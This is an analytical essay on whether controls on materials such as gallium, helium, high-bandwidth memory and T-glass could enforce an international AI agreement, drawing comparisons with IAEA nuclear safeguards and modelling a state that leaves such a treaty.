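The AI clause in Announcement No. 61 came closest to using material controls for AI governance. It would have let China refuse materials for some AI research, but China wrote the rule alone, for its own security, and never enforced it on foreign-made goods. The rule also set no standard, such as a compute limit or a safety test, that would guarantee a permit to developers who met it. The United States uses chip controls to try to slow AI development in China, its rival, but these controls are not part of a shared agreement that restricts both countries.

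The United States and China have at least discussed AI safety and minerals in the same negotiations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the summits in May and September 2026 produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks and to extend the trade truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi went further in November and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence. The United States was pressing China to ease its rare earth controls at the same meeting, but neither government appears to have offered minerals in return for limits on AI, or threatened to withhold them if the other broke such limits.

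## Whether an international AI agreement could be enforced through materials

Published designs for an international AI agreement would control chips, chip factories and chipmaking machines, and give raw materials almost no role. That seems right, because withholding a material would take months or years to reduce a country's supply of AI chips, could harm hospitals and other industries in the meantime, and would leave installed chips running. A few components and engineered materials, above all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), would be more useful, mainly for checking how many chips a factory makes.

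### What the published designs control

One of the most detailed designs is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, one five-hundredth of what Grok 4 used, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in declared and monitored facilities.

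Under the draft's article on chip production, inspectors would follow new chips from the making of processor dies and HBM through packaging, testing and assembly. The article also covers "key inputs", but the only example in the commentary is lithography machines. The draft's overview includes export controls on "chip manufacturing inputs", a phrase broad enough to include gallium or helium, but the production article mentions no raw materials.

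The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell each other AI chips, but the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of the equipment. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for much longer. The coalition could also cap yearly chip production to prevent a member from building up spare capacity and then leaving.

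Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) lists many ways to check compliance, and one entry explicitly covers raw materials. Under this proposal, intelligence agencies and an international body would track major parts of the supply chain, from raw materials to lithography machines and clean room components. Scher and Thiergart rate this as moderately feasible and expect it to take one to three years to prepare. But they doubt that raw materials are "sufficiently AI-specific" to be worth tracking, and they leave the details to others. They are more confident that intelligence agencies would notice a secret chip supply chain, because building one would be difficult.

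Two other studies mention a material, and both choose silicon wafers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls on chipmaking equipment and materials as needing significant effort to put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives a higher rating to one of the 20 mechanisms it assesses, which would restrict lithography machines, photomasks (the patterned plates used in lithography) and high-purity wafers, and monitor chip factories. It rates monitoring and equipment restrictions as ready to use now, and broader production controls as achievable without fundamental research. These ratings rely partly on existing export limits on ASML's lithography machines, so they are little evidence that restricting wafers would work.

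*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their policies by three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. It identifies 11 types of policy for new chips, including production caps, factory inspections and financial intelligence. Controls on raw materials are not among them, and only two of the eight proposals include export controls on chipmaking equipment.

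The omission matters less because Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to be the hardest problem. They estimate that about a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips they count worldwide would remain unaccounted for even after careful tracing. Controlling gallium or quartz cannot help find chips that already exist.

### Seven tests for an input

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why so many designs focus on chips. They identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms:

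- **Detectable:** large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of power, usually in large data centers.
- **Excludable:** whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and measure how fast they calculate.
- **Concentrated:** a few companies dominate the supply chain, and new competitors need years to enter it.

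A material should also be judged by three further tests. One is whether it is specific to AI. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, data center AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule on AI chips would have spared almost every other chip buyer, while a rule on a material that all chip factories use would have affected nearly all of them. AI's share of advanced chips has since risen to around 10%, but most of the harm from restricting such a material would still fall on buyers of other chips.

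The other two tests are how long stocks last and whether a cutoff would affect chips that are already installed.

The ratings below are rough judgments based on each input's market shares, stocks and uses. They do not come from Sastry and colleagues or any of the treaty designs. "Excludable" means that suppliers could deny the input to one chosen country. "Quantifiable" means that inspectors could estimate a country's AI chip output from how much of the input it uses.

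| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated | Specific to AI | How long stocks last | Stops installed chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallium | Low | Low | Low | Very high | No | About nine weeks for US users | No |
| Indium phosphide wafers | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Partly | Unknown | No |
| Helium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | No | Weeks at factories, longer with access to caverns | No |
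| High-purity quartz | Low | Medium | Low | High | No | At least weeks | No |
| Copper | Low | Low | Low | Low | No | As long as a buyer chooses to store it | No |
| Electrical steel | Low | Low | Low | Medium | No | Unknown, but transformers last decades | No |
| T-glass | Medium | High | Medium | Very high | Partly | Unknown, probably short | No |
| HBM | High | High | High | High | Almost entirely | Weeks, unless a buyer hoards it | No |
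| Lithography machines | High | High | High | Very high | No | Machines run for years | No |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be the most useful material for enforcing an agreement, because three companies make it, AI chips use almost all of it, and each processor model needs a fixed number of stacks. Lithography machines are even easier to deny to a country that has none, but a country that already has them can keep using them for a while, even if ASML stops supplying parts and service. T-glass and indium phosphide wafers would be the next most useful, and raw metals and gases the least.

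Gallium is the clearest example of why concentrated supply isn't enough to enforce an agreement, because AI chips barely need it. Akimitsu argues that controlling an input nobody else can supply means controlling the output, but this applies only when the output requires that input.

The last column is the same for every input. Helium is sealed inside many hard drives and copper is in every server, but neither runs out during normal use. Electricity would pass this test because chips stop running without it, but it would fail the test of AI-specificity.

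### Why chips resemble enriched uranium more than copper does

Many proposals take nuclear controls as their model. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), for example, calls for treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and for controlling the components used to make them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its inspectors rely on seals, cameras and visits, but also on bookkeeping. For each site, they compare the records with their own measurements:

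unexplained material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Measurements are never perfect, so the result is rarely zero. Inspectors therefore need to know how large a discrepancy would be dangerous. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives it as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For less enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses in processing, so they differ from the critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction.

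The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the IAEA should generally detect missing material in about the time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. Material closer to being usable in a weapon therefore needs more frequent checks.

An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues nearly does this by setting a limit of 16 H100s, which would need about two years to perform the banned 10^24 operations. A similar limit on materials would be useless because the amounts involved are so small. Sixteen modules like the Nvidia A100 contain about 59 grams of silicon and 22 kilograms of copper. At the record price of January 2026, the copper would cost around $290. Even a 100-megawatt data center, enough for roughly 100,000 H100s, would need about 3,900 tons of copper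 at S&P Global's rate, or 0.014% of a year's world demand.

Helium would be even harder to account for. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, and instruments can detect its radiation. But the helium used to cool wafers leaves no trace in the chips, and some of it escapes into the air. An inspector who found a shortfall in a chip factory's helium records could not tell whether the factory had made extra chips, leaked helium or changed its recycling equipment.

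Nuclear rules are far looser for raw materials than for fissionable material such as plutonium. Export guidelines published by the IAEA exempt up to 500 kilograms of natural uranium but only 50 grams of plutonium, a limit 10,000 times lower. They can also exempt natural uranium for non-nuclear products such as alloys or ceramics. A similar exemption for non-AI uses would cover nearly all copper, helium and gallium, because most buyers have nothing to do with AI.

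Sastry and colleagues compare chip production to uranium enrichment because both are slow, expensive and hard to hide. Chip production is easier to control in one respect, because some steps depend on a single company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of dual-use equipment that nuclear suppliers control. But chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect, and once someone has released a trained model, others can run it with far less compute than it took to train.

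The dangerous amount of compute also changes over time, whereas physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 H100s today would need less than one after three years. This is a major reason their draft restricts research on AI algorithms, and it makes any limit on materials even harder to set.

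Nuclear experience is still relevant despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, cites Baker's argument that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if inspectors focused on hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centers against their designs, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities, to make sure they have no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

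### Denying supply to a violator

If a state broke the agreement, the others could refuse to sell it chipmaking materials. This makes sense only against a state with its own advanced chip factories. If the violator buys finished chips from abroad, the others can stop selling it chips, which works sooner and harms fewer people.

The case for denying materials to a violator is strongest when it makes chips but imports an engineered material that it can't replace. China has few good substitutes for Japan's T-glass and insulating film. If Japan stopped selling China both materials, Chinese companies would have trouble packaging large AI processors after their stocks ran out. They might have to make smaller packages or accept more failures, but they could still produce some AI chips.

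Helium is a much worse choice because hospitals, which need it for MRI scanners, use at least as much of it as chipmakers do. In a country with this pattern of use, a medical exemption that let hospitals buy their normal amount would bring in enough helium for all the chip factories. The government could divert it from the hospitals to the factories. If other countries ended the exemption to prevent this, they would be shutting down the MRI scanners themselves.

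Evasion is easiest when a small amount of a restricted material is enough for many processors. Even at ten lasers per processor, linking 100,000 processors would take only a million lasers. If each laser needed a square millimeter of wafer and half of them failed, about 113 six-inch indium phosphide wafers would be enough. They would fit in five boxes of 25 and cost $565,000 at June 2026 prices. A lithography machine would be harder for a state to smuggle because it is larger than a bus and comes from one company that knows its customers.

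The states that control a material must also be willing to enforce the rules. China would not cut off its own gallium if it broke an agreement, and American helium producers would keep supplying American factories if the United States did. The draft agreement gives the two countries the first two seats on its Executive Council, which makes new decisions by consensus. Either could probably block a cutoff aimed at itself, so the other would have to act outside the council with whatever suppliers would join it.

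Companies and allied countries would bear much of the burden of enforcement. If T-glass sales to China were banned, the Japanese supplier Nittobo would lose customers, though it could easily replace them during the present shortage. The ban would hurt Japan more after the shortage ends. China could also respond by slowing exports of dysprosium, which Japanese magnet makers still need.

The threat of denial also encourages states to prepare for it. Sastry and colleagues warn that American chip controls give other countries a reason to build supply chains without American parts. A treaty would do the same if it made every member's chip industry depend on its rivals' goodwill. A member could legally build spare T-glass furnaces and stockpile helium for years, then leave once it no longer needed imports.

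*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could later use their "chokehold on compute" to strengthen an international AI agency. The proposal relies on chips, which suit this purpose better than materials because few buyers outside AI need them. However, years of one-sided controls could make China less willing to trust such an agency and more able to manage without it.

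### Watching purchases for hidden chip factories

Governments could also allow sales of the material and record who buys it. Hospitals and carmakers could then keep buying it, and buyers would have less reason to seek another supplier if reporting did not put their orders at risk.

Nuclear rules offer a precedent. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states requires a report on each export of listed equipment and non-nuclear materials from the European Community. The report gives the identity and quantity of the goods and where the buyer intends to use them. Such rules cover graphite, a non-nuclear material that some reactors use to slow neutrons. They exclude pencils and most industrial graphite, because nuclear-grade graphite must have very few neutron-absorbing impurities and a density above 1.5 grams per cubic centimeter.

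A chip agreement could use the same approach for materials that have a distinct chip grade. It would cover the purest crucibles, 300-millimeter wafers and T-glass, but not sand or ordinary quartz. Few factories make single-crystal wafers, so inspectors would have a manageable number of sellers to watch. They would learn more from a combination of purchases than from any single one. For example, a company with no declared chip factory would have trouble explaining why it needed advanced wafers, tungsten hexafluoride and a large supply of pure helium at the same site.

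Ordinary chip factories buy the same materials as AI chip factories, which weakens enforcement through materials. An H100-sized processor covers 814 square millimeters, so a 300-millimeter wafer holds about 60 of them. If half of them worked, 100,000 processors would take about 3,300 wafers, or 133 boxes of 25. A country with a large phone chip industry could take these wafers from its normal orders without attracting attention.

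A secret factory would also be easier to notice by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can now build a covert factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Smaller factories might be enough if weaker chips became dangerous, but they expect hidden data centers would become impossible to find before hidden factories did. Purchase records would therefore mostly confirm what inspectors learned by tracking lithography machines and watching construction sites.

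Material records could be more valuable inside declared factories, where a company might make more chips than it reports. Suppose that a packaging plant receives 8 million HBM stacks in a year and its inventory of stacks does not change. It declares 900,000 processors with eight stacks each, which accounts for 7.2 million. If 5% of the delivered stacks normally fail, failures would account for another 400,000. The remaining 400,000 would be enough for 50,000 undeclared processors.

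That calculation works only if inspectors can count stocks and verify failure rates, which manufacturers treat as trade secrets. Companies hold spare HBM for ordinary commercial reasons, as Nvidia did at the end of 2025. Without access to warehouses, inspectors could easily mistake a reserve for a secret production line, or the reverse.

Governments may object to the reporting. A purchase registry would give every state with access to it the kind of information China already gets from export licences, and a rival could use it to choose the most damaging export ban. An international body could keep the details secret and report only discrepancies, but members would have to trust its staff not to leak the details.

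### Using materials as a counter-threat

The threat of withholding materials might also discourage countries from breaking an agreement, even if nobody carries it out. China could threaten to stop exporting magnets and heavy rare earths if the United States resumed banned AI training. The United States and its allies could threaten to stop selling HBM, T-glass and chipmaking equipment if China resumed it.

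Enforcing an agreement by banning exports of materials would be less dangerous than some alternatives. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter each other from destabilizing AI projects by threatening sabotage. An export ban does not damage another country's data centers, and the government that imposed it can reverse it within days. Governments may also find a rival's threat to stop exports more credible than a threat to attack.

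In the simplest case, the threat deters a state if

probability that the other side acts × expected loss > expected gain from leaving

The threat of losing gallium looks too weak to enforce an international AI agreement. By USGS's 2024 estimate, a year without China's gallium would cost the United States output worth only about 0.3% of the AI industry's yearly capital spending. Even if damage to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea made the loss ten times as large, it would be small compared with what a government might expect to gain from superintelligence.

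Magnets would be a stronger threat because a shortage quickly stops car factories. The material does not have to be specific to AI if the aim is to put pressure on a government. Hurting carmakers may be a good way to do that, though it is a poor way to stop an AI company from getting chips. The drawback is that the people who lose their jobs have no part in the decision to train an AI model.

A counter-threat to cut off supplies also needs a reliable promise to maintain them while the other country keeps the rules. If that country expects to lose its supply anyway, the threat gives it no reason to comply. For the threat to support an AI agreement, China and the United States would probably have to stop using the same goods as leverage in other disputes, and their short trade truce is far from that.

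Leverage from materials may also not last long enough. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until researchers can make superintelligence safe, which they think could take decades. China's hold on heavy rare earths will probably start to weaken around 2028, and China is also trying to make its own HBM and chipmaking machines. If one side became self-sufficient first, it could leave the agreement with little to lose while the other remained vulnerable. The agreement might be least stable just before that point, because the side losing its leverage would have a reason to use it while it still could.

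### If a state left with its chips installed

Suppose a state leaves the agreement with its own chip factories and 100,000 H100s, about as many as one very large data center holds. Every other country immediately stops selling it chipmaking materials.

**After one month**, the cutoff would have changed almost nothing about the country's AI. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 operations in less than three hours. In 30 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations, half as many as went into Grok 4. The factories would also still be running, using stored materials and wafers already in production. The other countries would have to rely on faster measures, such as sanctions, negotiation or physically disabling the data center.

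**After one year**, the cutoff could matter, depending on what it covered and how long the state had prepared. Suppose the state started with 100,000 chips and would otherwise have grown its stock to 250,000. If the cutoff stopped all new chips from the first day and 10% of the existing chips failed, the state would have 90,000. If stockpiled materials let it keep expanding for six months, it would have about 150,000. But even after a year, cutting off a single material would in most cases not stop production, because the state could ration its supply and give AI chips priority over phones.

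A complete halt in chip production would make a very large difference after five years. The table shows effective compute, which includes the gain from better algorithms, relative to what the state had when it left. It assumes that the halt begins on the first day, that 10% of chips fail each year and that algorithms improve threefold a year.

| Time after leaving | H100s with normal growth | H100s with no new chips | Effective compute with normal growth | Effective compute with no new chips |
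| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 108,000 | 99,000 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| One year | 250,000 | 90,000 | 7.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Five years | 9.8 million | 59,000 | 24,000 times | 140 times |

After five years without new chips, the state would have only 0.6% of the hardware it could otherwise have had, but its effective compute would still have grown 140-fold. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms and the state's supply would be shrinking. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved only 16-fold, effective compute would still grow about ninefold. The countries still in the agreement would have restricted their own training and research, so they could fall behind the state they were trying to stop.

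A raw material cutoff would be unlikely to hold for five years. The targeted state could add gallium recovery to its refineries, extract helium from natural gas, build indium phosphide wafer plants or buy through third countries. HBM and T-glass would take longer if the state lacked the know-how, and the most advanced lithography machines took ASML and its partners decades to develop. If anything still limited the state's chip output after five years, it would probably be machines or components.

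The effect of a state leaving the agreement depends heavily on how many chips it has at the time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world had first dismantled its AI chips and their supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. A state that left would then need lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and chip-grade materials before it could train anything, and other countries would have years to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against requiring dismantlement because they think inspectors can monitor chips well enough, and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

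In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues described a middle course, a worldwide halt to the production of new AI chips. They argue that rival states could easily verify the halt and that it could delay dangerous AI by decades, but only if it began before companies had built enough compute for it. If the world's stock of AI compute has kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it is now about five times as large as it was then.
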